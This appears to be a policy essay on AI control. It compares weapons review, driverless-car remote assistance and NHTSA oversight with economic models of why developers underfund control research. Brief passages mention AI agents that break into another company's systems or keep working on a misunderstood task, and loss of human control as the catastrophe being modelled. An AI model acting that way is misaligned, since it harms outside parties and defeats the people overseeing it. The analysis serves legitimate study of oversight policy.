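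On paper, this covers most of what control requires. Outsiders cannot tell how well it works, because the Pentagon does not discuss individual reviews. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the Pentagon could not comment on the process for any particular weapon, and in June 2026 DefenseScoop (2026) still described the Pentagon as largely unforthcoming.

The last known revision of the Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons systems came in January 2023 and left its core unchanged, according to Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version appears to have become public by early December. Gallego worries that a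 rapid rewrite could compress testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Annual review could have the opposite effect, since it gives officials a regular chance to tighten rules that the technology has outgrown.

Other military guidance is moving towards less human direction. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a targeting doctrine that describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. At present a human initiates these actions. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always involved in critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That can be true now even if the doctrine's description of future systems is also accurate. But monitoring an action is harder than initiating it if, as Wiener feared, the machine finishes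 before the person monitoring it has understood what it is doing.

### Driverless cars and the people who help them

Private investors pay for most driverless-car development, and there is no public budget for it like the Pentagon's. In February 2026, Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, raised $16 billion in a single funding round. Waymo pays for its tests and remote staff from its own accounts, which outsiders cannot see.

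Waymo's remote assistance differs from remote driving because the car's own software keeps control of the steering and brakes. When a car meets a scene it cannot interpret, such as cones that seem to close every lane, it sends camera views and a question to a person in an operations centre. The person answers or suggests a path around the obstacle, and the software can reject the suggestion. The system can work over a slow connection because nobody has to brake from a distance, but it depends on the car detecting that it needs help.

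Cruise, a Waymo competitor that General Motors later closed, disclosed in 2023 that it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars and that its cars received help 2 to 4% of the time. At those rates, an assistant would be busy between 30% and 80% of the time. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 assistants were on duty at any moment for a fleet of about 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. Each assistant covers fewer cars when part of the fleet is parked. With 43 cars on the road, one assistant can keep up only if each car needs help less than about 2.3% of the time.

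The ratio that is adequate on an ordinary day can also fail when a single cause affects the whole fleet at once. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but some sent requests for a person to confirm. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and waiting cars blocked streets.

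The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for car safety, does not approve cars before sale, but it can investigate defects and order recalls. Its office for automation safety, set up in 2023, had about seven people, and press reports said that government job cuts in February 2025 removed three of them. Defect investigators work in a separate, larger office, so the number understates NHTSA's ability to respond to crashes. It better reflects how many specialists were available to work out in advance what companies should have to prove about a driverless car.

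NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot focused on human supervision. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. Investigators reviewed 956 crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. In more than half of the crashes with enough data to judge, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's checks on driver attention were too weak for a system that let drivers do so little. In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars and sent them software with stronger warnings. Crashes continued, and in April 2024 NHTSA opened a second investigation to determine whether the recall had worked.

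### The case for the present balance

Defenders of current spending can point out that the test office's budget covers only part of testing, since programmes pay for their own tests, and that developers have good reason to find faults before a customer does. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that Project Agincourt, the team building a new Autonomous Warfare Command for the Pentagon, wants to use evidence from competitions, exercises and combat to decide which systems receive more money. Independent reviews can also duplicate each other, and dropping a true duplicate loses nothing of value. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that a September 2026 memorandum on counter-drone systems stops the services from repeating a safety review unless a material change creates new risk.

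The argument is right about who pays, so the cuts to the test office do not show that the Pentagon tests its weapons less, but they do mean that fewer independent people read the results. A programme manager with a deadline has reason to interpret a doubtful result generously. Test office staff also told GAO they feared the services could use a faster acquisition route to avoid some tests. The new command is due to begin work by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) lists milestones for careers, legal powers and the choice of a commander. MeriTalk notes that the project's letter gave no date for operational testing.

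Exercises are also better at measuring effectiveness than rare errors. If a weapon makes 300 attacks in trials without hitting a wrong target, the usual statistical bound (three divided by the number of trials) gives 95% confidence only that its error rate is below 1%. A force that used it 10,000 times could still hit up to 100 wrong targets. Monitoring after deployment would catch some of the errors that trials miss, but three of the ten project officials whom GAO surveyed did not know whether their systems would be monitored. The survey can't establish how common this gap is, because it covered only ten of more than 300 AI projects and some of the ten were at an early stage. KJZZ reports that most of the officials had taken at least first steps to follow the guidelines.

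The other defence is that autonomy itself prevents harm, because machines do not get drunk, tired or distracted. The evidence for this is good for cars. A study by Waymo's researchers, covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver, found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on comparable roads. The company's staff chose the comparison, but outsiders can check it using the crash reports that NHTSA requires. The study covers too few miles to settle whether the cars also reduce deaths, since American drivers average roughly one death per 80 million miles. No comparable public record exists for autonomous weapons, and the safety record of taxis is a poor guide to them because weapons face enemies who try to deceive them.

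### How far the comparison extends to general AI

Waymo's evidence depends on a narrow task. Its cars drive on mapped streets in chosen cities, and every mile tests the same skill. A general AI agent may edit a database and then negotiate a contract, so its operators have no unit like the mile for measuring safe experience. Directive 3000.09 sets similar limits to Waymo's by confining a weapon to an area and a length of time. Developers can also restrict an agent's tools and permissions, but each restriction removes some of the generality that customers pay for.

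The recall system for cars applies only partly to AI. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can change or withdraw it for every user at once, more easily than Tesla can update a car. But if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, it cannot withdraw the copies other people hold. No US agency has a standing power to order recalls of general AI as NHTSA can for cars, and the audits that developers have accepted are voluntary.

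The staffing problem applies to software agents with less change. Thousands of agents built on one model share its weaknesses, so they may all need help at once, as Waymo's cars did during a power outage. A company that employs only enough people to monitor its agents on an average day will have too few when that happens. Software agents may also give less warning than taxis, because a confused taxi usually stops where its passengers and other drivers can see it, while an agent that has misunderstood its task may keep working.

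## Why developers spend more on capability than on control

A company that keeps enough supervisors on duty for a rare mass failure has to pay them on ordinary days too. If the failure would mainly harm outsiders (an externality, in economists' terms), they get most of the benefit of this spending, and a company that counts only its own costs and revenue will hire too few supervisors. For the same reason, it will spend too little on control research.

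Suppose a developer has $100 million to spend. Spending it on capability research would bring in $150 million, while spending it on control research would reduce the chance of a disaster by one in 10,000. The disaster would do $10 trillion of damage, including the loss of the developer, which is worth $500 billion. The control research is therefore worth $1 billion to the world, but only $50 million to the developer's owners, who cannot lose more than the company. They will choose capability even if they have estimated the danger correctly.

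Capability research also benefits outsiders, since customers may get more from a better model than they pay for it, and competitors copy its methods. If the capability research in the example were worth $400 million to everyone combined, the developer would keep 38% of that value, compared with 5% of the value of control research. The argument depends on this difference, so it doesn't apply to failures that mainly hurt the developer, such as an agent that deletes the company's own files.

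The gap between spending on capability and spending on control would narrow if developers had to pay for more of the harm their systems cause. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, argues that the race to build general AI will stop only if developers bear the cost of ruin, and derives how much private liability would make waiting worthwhile for them. But liability is least effective for the largest disasters, because no court can collect $10 trillion from a company worth $500 billion.

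### The race model

Competition gives developers another reason to neglect control. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ. It then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

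A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

For example, suppose team A has a capability of 0.8, team B has 0.5, both know this, and e = 0.5. If A chose complete safety, its score would be −0.2. B could then win with a safety level just under 0.7. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.7 to B, while letting A win would be worth only 0.5. A therefore has to reduce its precautions until B no longer gains by lowering its own safety level enough to win.

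This happens when A's safety level is 0.6 and its score is 0.2. To win, B would have to lower its safety level to just below 0.3. Its AI would then work about 30% of the time, for a payoff of about 0.3. If B lets A win, A succeeds 60% of the time and B values that success at 0.5, so B's payoff is also 0.3. A therefore wins, with a 40% chance of disaster. Both teams would have been better off if A had been completely safe and B had still let it win, because A would have received 1 instead of 0.6, and B 0.5 instead of 0.3.

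In general, when capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If B's capability were 0.7 instead of 0.5, A's lead would shrink to 0.1, its safety level would fall to 0.2, and the chance of disaster would be 80%.

The paper's formulas also give the average chance of disaster over all possible capabilities. With μ = 1 they produce these results:

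| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous in all of these cases. The race is safer when teams know less, because a team that does not know it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has no reason to cut its precautions in response. The danger also falls as skill matters more relative to risk-taking. If μ rises from 1 to 4, the chance of disaster for two teams with e = 1 and full information falls from 67% to 23%.

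The model assumes that each team chooses its precautions once, that the winner takes everything, and that every precaution slows a team down. The last assumption is wrong for control work that also makes an AI system more capable.

### What later models change

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. In its model, when more companies share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed. This agrees with the older model by Armstrong and colleagues, but that model left out budgets, so the newer one bears more directly on the share of resources spent on control.

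When the market exceeds a critical size, companies in the model continue to race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win. This could explain why some executives warn of disaster while investing billions in the technology that might cause it. It could also explain why they ask for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone reduces the pressure to cut safety. Critics suspect such rules would mainly protect incumbents' profits, though an executive could have both motives.

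In the model, extra resources per company always bring AGI sooner, but they can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on the size of the market. When there are few companies, each may use the extra resources to improve safety as well as speed.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the effect of the externality from that of the race. In the model, three labs choose how much compute to put into capability research. A lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, and a disaster at any lab ruins all three. Gan calculates how much a month's delay would have to reduce the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added up) for a lab to accept it. If one rule set the pace for all three, they would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for receiving their profits later. A competing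 lab would demand about 8.3 points. Of the difference, 0.5 points arise because each lab counts only a third of the hazard it creates, and 7.5 because delay reduces its chance of winning the prize.

Competition's large lead over the externality in these numbers partly reflects how Gan built the model. Gan set the strength of competition at whatever level would make the labs spend half their compute on capability research. The relative importance of the two causes also depends on how dangerous the technology is. If development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in disaster, competition for the prize accounts for about 65% of the extra risk that racing creates, averaged over two ways of calculating it. If the chance is 25%, competition accounts for 44%, and the externality is the larger cause.

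The model also explains speed better than it explains the control share, because it fixes safety research at 5% of compute. When Gan raises this to 25% for every lab, the labs respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of compute. The chance of disaster falls from 75% to 54%. With the same safety share, a common rule on speed would lower it to 4%. The labs take all of the extra compute from their customers, and the model leaves out what those customers pay. Real developers need that revenue, so they would probably speed up less.

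In some models, developers race only under certain conditions. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. A company that gets ahead of this knowledge exposes both to a disaster that would end their profits. If the hazard is low, both race. If it is high enough, self-interest alone makes them wait for safety to catch up. In between, either outcome is possible. Faster progress in safety knowledge also makes restraint easier to sustain. The pauses that followed the incidents of 2026 fit this model, since those incidents made the danger harder for developers to dismiss. However, the companies consider only their own lost profits, so they may keep racing at a level of risk that the public would reject.

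Fudenberg and Koh also reach a different conclusion about information. They find that restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide new capabilities until release, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In the 2013 model, each team moves once, so knowing about its rivals only helps a team decide how far to cut its precautions. Frontier developers release models every few months and watch one another closely, so the repeated game describes them better, which is a reason for openness about capabilities.

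Evidence on how people behave in such races is limited. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had chosen it. Being ahead tended to make them more careful, as the 2013 formula would suggest. Players in an experiment have far less at stake than a company's board, so the direction of these effects is more informative than their size.

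### What customers pay for

The opposing view is that developers already have strong commercial reasons to invest in control. A model that ignores instructions is hard to sell. Alignment training helped turn programs that continued a text into assistants that people would pay for. A business that lets an agent work in its accounts will want to limit what the agent can access, keep a record of what it does and reverse its mistakes. A developer that cannot offer these controls may lose the contract to a competitor.

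The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader version of this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did, because organisations need time to adapt to it. Poorly controlled AI would often make too many mistakes to be worth using, so businesses would have reason to demand control before giving it important work. Narayanan and Kapoor also stress that alignment training is only one means of control. Businesses can audit and monitor a system and restrict its access, as they already do with other software.

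Driverless taxis offer some evidence that the market rewards safety. In October 2023 one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. California suspended the company's permits, and General Motors abandoned the driverless-taxi business the following year after spending billions on it. Investors continued to back Waymo, which had a better safety record. But these outcomes were not due to the market alone, since a regulator took Cruise's cars off the road.

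Investors also fund companies that promise safety. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The company says its only product will be a safe superintelligence and that it will keep safety ahead of capability. It has raised a reported $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia, according to figures from The Economist cited in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026). It is one of 29 new research companies, not all focused on safety, that together raised $23 billion in two years.

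The investments show that a promise of safety does not necessarily deter investors. They are weaker evidence of demand for control research, because Safe Superintelligence promises a superintelligence as well as safety, and its investors may mainly want a share of the prize described in the race models. Fewer than 35% of the 29 companies had a commercial product, so most had not yet learned what customers would pay for.

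The market argument is strongest for failures that customers can observe. Suppose a business gives an agent 1,000 tasks a day. If the agent disobeys instructions once in 100 tasks, the business will see ten failures a day and complain or leave. If the agent does something disastrous once in 10 million tasks, the business would wait 27 years on average to see it. Across 100,000 such customers, however, there would be ten disasters a day. The developer can notice this pattern much more easily than any customer, but it also has reason to keep quiet about it.

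Even customers who know the risk may be unwilling to pay for protection if the harm would fall on somebody else. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the victim was another company. A business choosing between two agents would have little commercial reason to pay extra for the one less likely to attack others, unless it expected to be held responsible.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept a version of this point. They describe how companies in earlier industries, such as steamboats and mining, competed by neglecting safety because other people bore the cost and customers could not judge the danger. In their view, regulation ended this kind of competition by making the companies bear the cost. Both sides can therefore agree that customers pay for obedience in everyday use. They disagree about how much of the danger lies in rare failures and whether the methods customers pay for will also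 prevent those failures. Some of these methods will help, since a log that shows a billing error can also show an intrusion.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI's Superalignment project is a useful test because it aimed to control systems that did not yet exist, so no customer was asking for it. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI announced a team under Sutskever and Jan Leike that would try to work out within four years how to steer AI much smarter than people. The company promised the effort 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023.

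This was a smaller promise than 20% of all future compute. OpenAI could have kept it by giving the project a fixed amount of compute, equal to 20% of the company's total in July 2023. If that total grew fourfold a year, as Epoch AI estimated for 2024 and 2025, the project's share would have fallen to 5% a year later and a little over 1% after two years.

By most accounts the company did not provide even this much. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received the promised compute. Quartz, citing Fortune's report, wrote that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips. OpenAI did not immediately comment to Quartz. According to a daily.dev summary of a later New Yorker investigation, the team received 1 to 2% of compute, but the summary does not make clear of what total.

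Sutskever and Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). By August, several more of the company's safety researchers had left. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Goldman (2024).

The reports rely heavily on anonymous sources, some of whom may have lost an argument about resources. OpenAI had also promised the compute to the whole problem and expected many teams to contribute, so other teams could have used some of it for alignment. Office politics may also have mattered. Sutskever had helped the board remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and was rarely seen after Altman returned a few days later. Even so, the outcome is what one would expect from the externality argument, since the benefits of this work are distant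 and go mostly to outsiders. It does not refute the market argument, which implies more spending on making current products obedient.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's reversal is easier to connect to the race models because the company gave competition as a reason. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped this commitment. Under it, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies largely on published safety plans and risk reports instead.

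Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the developer that stopped will no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. Under the new policy, Anthropic's caution depends on the size of its lead, as team A's does in the race model.

The models support the company's reasoning only in part. In Gan's main scenario, one lab cuts its capability research almost to zero and its two rivals reduce theirs from 50% to 35% of compute. The chance of disaster falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction expected if the same limit applied to all three labs. Restraint by one lab therefore helps, but much less than a common rule. Anthropic could reply that Gan's labs are equally careful, whereas its own argument depends on its rivals being less careful than it is. Outsiders cannot easily check whether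 they are, and every developer has an interest in believing that it is more careful than its rivals.

Dropping the pledge did not end all restraint. Gan's paper on the allocation of compute cites Anthropic's registration statement, in which the company says it has delayed releases and limited access to new models so that safety measures could keep up. This may have cost it some sales, but a company that feared losing customers over a bad release could do the same, so the delays do not show that Anthropic was protecting outsiders at its own expense.

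According to the same statement, demand for Anthropic's compute has historically exceeded supply, and the company's strategy puts frontier research first. Gan infers that Anthropic values compute for research more than the revenue it could earn by serving more customers, partly because research keeps it ahead of its rivals. If Gan is right, what customers want now has less influence on how Anthropic divides its compute than one would expect from the market argument.

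Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that a company can sometimes gain by committing to a slower and safer course, because its competitors should then slow down too. UChicago Harris notes that the commitment has to be credible. Anthropic could change or withdraw its pledge without anyone else's consent if keeping it became expensive, so its competitors had little reason to slow down in response.

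## How large the control share should be

A commitment to put more into control research should specify how much. In 2023 OpenAI committed 20% of its existing compute. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers asked funders to devote at least one-third of their AI R&D spending to safety and ethical use. Gan cites both targets. Bengio and Hinton helped invent the methods behind today's AI systems, so their request carried authority, but the one-third figure looks like a judgement about priorities rather than the result of a calculation.

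The target would give safety and ethical use a third of the R&D budget. That is more than five times the 6% of R&D compute that Anthropic reported for one week of 2026. Because the category is so broad, only part of the money would go to control research. If control research received 58% of it, matching its proportion of safety papers at the main conferences, its share of the R&D budget would be about 19%. Any spending on ethical use would lower that share further.

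### What AI researchers say

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who publish on AI and asks how much priority society should give to safety research. The share who wanted "more" or "much more" than at the time rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*. DailyAI reported about 70% for 2023. AI Impacts published its latest round in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. In that round, 72% wanted more, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

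These answers show whether researchers want more safety research, but not how much more. Someone who wants to raise its share of compute from 5% to 6% would answer "more", and so would someone who wants to raise it to half. Safety's share of papers at the three main conferences nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, yet the proportion of researchers who wanted more safety research hardly changed. Perhaps most of them thought the growth was far too small, or perhaps the question measures general approval of safety, which would stay high at almost any level of spending.

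The latest sample is large but not representative of the industry. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 of them. People who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. Staff at frontier developers are probably underrepresented, since their employers publish less and less in those venues. The answers also predate the incidents of 2026.

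The researchers' worries suggest that many of them want safety research in the wide sense. When AI Impacts asked about the next 30 years, 83% thought misinformation aided by AI deserved substantial or extreme concern. Only 46% thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals, the danger that control research mainly addresses.

They also disagreed about which pace of development would make them most optimistic, with 34% choosing a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. If the same people answered both questions, at least 38% wanted more safety research without choosing slower progress. To expand safety research without slowing progress, the resources would have to come from outside capability research, such as from taxpayers or AI companies' customers.

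### What avoiding a catastrophe is worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tried to calculate what fraction of GDP people should spend to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone. He assumed that they care only about their own lives, not about future generations.

Jones's calculation begins with the value of a statistical life, which US agencies set at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. This means, for example, that 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of death, which would save one of them on average. At the same rate, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than US GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones told Stanford GSB (2026) that even a 1% risk justifies measures that are large in economic terms, so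 nobody has to believe in a 90% risk before acting.

Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic. Faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3%, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by cutting back their economic activity. Jones admits that the comparison has many limits, and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount.

He then derives a rule for the best level of spending:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

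Here s is the fraction of GDP that people spend on reducing the risk, δ is the probability of catastrophe, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so $10 million is about 180 years' worth. The last input, η, is the effectiveness of spending, measured as the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%.

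With η = 0.01 and δ = 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%. For the United States, that is roughly $500 billion a year. Adding this to the roughly $1 trillion that the world invests each year in AI chips and data centres would make it a third of the combined total. This matches the target of Bengio and his colleagues only by coincidence, since the two totals cover different things.

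### Which input drives the result

Jones regards 1.8% as a lower bound. In his full model, effectiveness depends on how much people have already spent. The baseline has a 1% risk that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and each year's worth of GDP spent halves what remains of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. This total of 1.58 years of GDP removes two-thirds of the removable part and lowers the overall risk from 1% to 0.67%.

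The following results come from changing one input at a time:

| Input | Baseline value | Lower value, and best spending | Higher value, and best spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without any spending | 1% | 0.5%: 8.3% of GDP | 2%: 23.2% |
| Part of the risk that spending can remove | 50% | 20%: 5.9% | 80%: 20.8% |
| Part of that removed by one year's GDP | 50% | 20%: 7.2% | 80%: 12.5% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million: 8.3% | $15 million: 20.2% |
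| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5: 16.9% | 20: 10.2% |

Halving the risk has the same effect on the best level of spending as halving the value of a life, because the model multiplies the two together. The best level of spending falls if money achieves much less than in the baseline, because it would be wasted, but also if money achieves much more, because less of it is needed.

Whether to spend anything at all also depends on effectiveness. Jones's approximate test multiplies the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove (0.5) by the number of years (10) and by the value of removing that risk, in years of income (0.6). The baseline result is 3. The best amount to spend would be zero if the result were below 1, which would happen if money were five times less effective or if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

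Jones ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in a third.

Some of these inputs are much better known than others. Regulators have used the value of a statistical life for decades. Jones's 1% risk is cautious compared with the median answer of 10% from researchers in the AI Impacts survey, though that question also covered a permanent loss of human power. There is almost no evidence on effectiveness. Jones sets η at 0.01 in the short formula, a value he calls plausible, but it works out to 0.275 in the full model's baseline. This change in η accounts for nearly all of the difference between 1.8% and 15.8% of GDP, so anyone who quotes the larger number is relying on an optimistic guess about how well safety spending works.

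The larger number is also too large a sum to spend on research. For the United States alone it would be about $4.6 trillion a year, more than four times what the world invests in AI chips and data centres. In 2020 people protected themselves from Covid mainly by doing without things, which suggests that Jones's result is better read as the value of everything a society might give up for a lower risk, including the benefits of having advanced AI sooner. A research budget would be only one part of that.

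In *Existential AI risk*, a published discussion of the calculation, Chevalier (2025) accepts its main conclusion, that society should invest significantly against the threat, but points out that Jones does not say who would do the spending. One natural assumption, she writes, is that each government would spend in proportion to its country's GDP. But a government acting alone would have much less reason to spend. Suppose Jones's baseline describes the whole world, and a country with a quarter of world output considers only its own citizens. A year of its GDP buys a quarter as much safety, so the result of the test falls from 3 to about 1 or slightly less, and the country should spend little or nothing. Because of this externality, which also affects developers, the calculation may justify heavy spending by all countries together but none by a country acting alone.

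### Gan's model of a developer's compute

Gan's model translates directly into a control share, unlike Jones's fraction of GDP, because it describes how one developer divides its compute. The developer starts with 50% in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% in serving customers. Its total compute doubles every six months.

The model covers the period from the first AI that can automate coding to one that outperforms top experts. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control over AI. Gan then asks how a regulator could reduce this probability most, given a limit on how much customers lose.

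The pace of capability progress is proportional to the square root of the compute used for capability research. Halving that compute therefore slows progress to 71% of its former pace and delays the end of the period by about four months.

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge. How fast the stock grows depends on safety's share of compute, s:

y = 1/2 + 1/2 × √(s / 5%)

At the starting share of 5%, y is 1. Half of this learning, such as what the developer finds out by studying models already in use, needs no dedicated compute. The other half has diminishing returns. If the developer doubles s to 10%, the square root becomes 1.41 and y becomes 1.21, so twice as much safety compute produces about a fifth more learning.

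Knowledge then reduces the hazard, which is the chance per month of a catastrophe if none has happened so far. Gan multiplies the hazard by e^(−S), where S is the stock of knowledge and grows by 0.086 × y each month. At y = 1, a month of research reduces all later hazard by about 8%. After a year with 5% of compute used for safety, the hazard is 36% of what it would have been without any learning. The figure is 29% with 10% of compute and 19% with 25%. Gan then adds up the hazard over the whole period to get a total, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

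The next table shows what happens if safety receives a larger constant share of compute, taken from customers' share. Capability research stays at 50%, so every new capability arrives on its original date. Gan reports the losses and probabilities, and the shares follow from the model's formulas.

| Safety's share of all compute | Safety's share of R&D compute | Services customers lose | Probability of catastrophe |
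|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 0% | 75% |
| 14.8% | 23% | 11.5% | 58% |
| 30.7% | 38% | 34.5% | 41% |
| 45.7% | 48% | 69.1% | 31% |

The 14.8% share (14.77% before rounding) in Gan's main case follows from a limit that Gan chose. Under that limit, customers may lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would have received during the period, or about two months' worth. The model shows the most efficient way to improve safety within the limit, but it does not determine what the limit, and therefore the share, should be.

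Jones's reasoning suggests that the control share should be higher. Going from the second row to the third lowers the probability of catastrophe by 17 percentage points. At $10 million a life, that reduction would be worth $1.7 million to each person if losing control of AI were as bad as death. Even someone who thought it a hundredth as bad would value the reduction at $17,000, which is probably more than most people would lose by having somewhat less AI for 18 months. Anyone who accepts both Gan's risk figures and Jones's value of life would therefore favor a control share near or above the one-third target, which lies between the two rows when measured as a share of R&D compute.

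### More safety compute early

A share that falls as capability rises works better than a constant one. Gan tested rules that vary the share with capability while keeping the loss to customers at 11.5%. The best rule starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research and lowers the share step by step, until it is back at 5% by the time capability has advanced halfway. The probability of catastrophe falls to 51%, compared with 58% under the constant share.

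A much simpler rule does almost as well. The developer gives safety 26% of its compute until capability is 30% of the way to the end, and 5% after that. The probability is then 52%.

Early work has two advantages in the model. Knowledge gained at the start reduces the hazard in every later month, including the most dangerous ones. Customers also lose less by giving up compute early, when the developer has fewer chips and weaker models to serve them with.

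If the probability at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the best schedule lowers it to 14%. If it is 10%, the schedule lowers it to about 5%. In all these cases the schedule removes a little under half of the total hazard, so the case for moving compute into safety early does not depend on the 75% figure.

In some older economic models of growth and risk, a society instead shifts resources towards safety as it gets richer, because extra consumption matters less to people who already have plenty. Gan gives customers' services the same weight at every date and assumes that the danger ends with the 18-month period, and both assumptions favour early spending.

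### Customers or capability research

A regulator could take compute for safety research from capability research instead of from customers. This delays every new capability, so safety knowledge has longer to build up before the dangerous ones arrive. At the 14.8% allocation, moving a unit of compute from capability research to safety reduces the hazard by 25% more than moving a unit from customers.

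The delay hurts customers, however. They wait longer for better models and for the end of the period, when capability research stops and its chips become available for other uses. The harm from the second wait depends on whether customers could use those chips.

Gan puts the dividing line at 63.5%. If customers could use more than this share of the developer's compute after the period ends, the compute for extra safety research should come out of their allocation. If they could use less, some should come from capability research as well. Customers who could use all the released chips would have 95% of the compute, so they would lose a lot from delay. If they could use none of these chips, they would stay at 45%, and the best constant split would be 41% for capability research, 14% for safety and 45% for customers. The probability of catastrophe would then be 55%, three percentage points lower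 than if the extra compute had come only from customers.

The dividing line depends on other conditions. When capability research begins with more than 64% of all compute, each point taken from it causes less delay, and the compute for control research should come from there however much customers could use. Gan thinks this applies to Anthropic, because at least 73% of its compute spending did not serve paying customers. But not all of that was capability research, so the true share may be below 64%. About half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 went to R&D, which would put its share below 64%.

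The answer also depends on how much safety research the regulator wants. As customers give up more compute, each further unit is worth more to them. Once they have lost about 30% of their services, taking compute from capability research would do less harm than taking it from customers in any case. At that point, safety research would have about 28% of all compute, or 36% of R&D compute. A modest increase in the control share may therefore be possible without slowing AI, but a large one should probably slow it.

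### How far to trust the numbers

Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The same example puts the probability at 40% if developers first have to make a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe. Gan treats this requirement as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start of the period and sets the rate of learning so that such a pause would lower the probability from 75% to 40%.

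So two judgements from one scenario determine both how great the danger is and how quickly research reduces it. The model cannot provide evidence that safety research works, because Gan assumed that it does. It adds comparisons between ways of paying for the research and between schedules.

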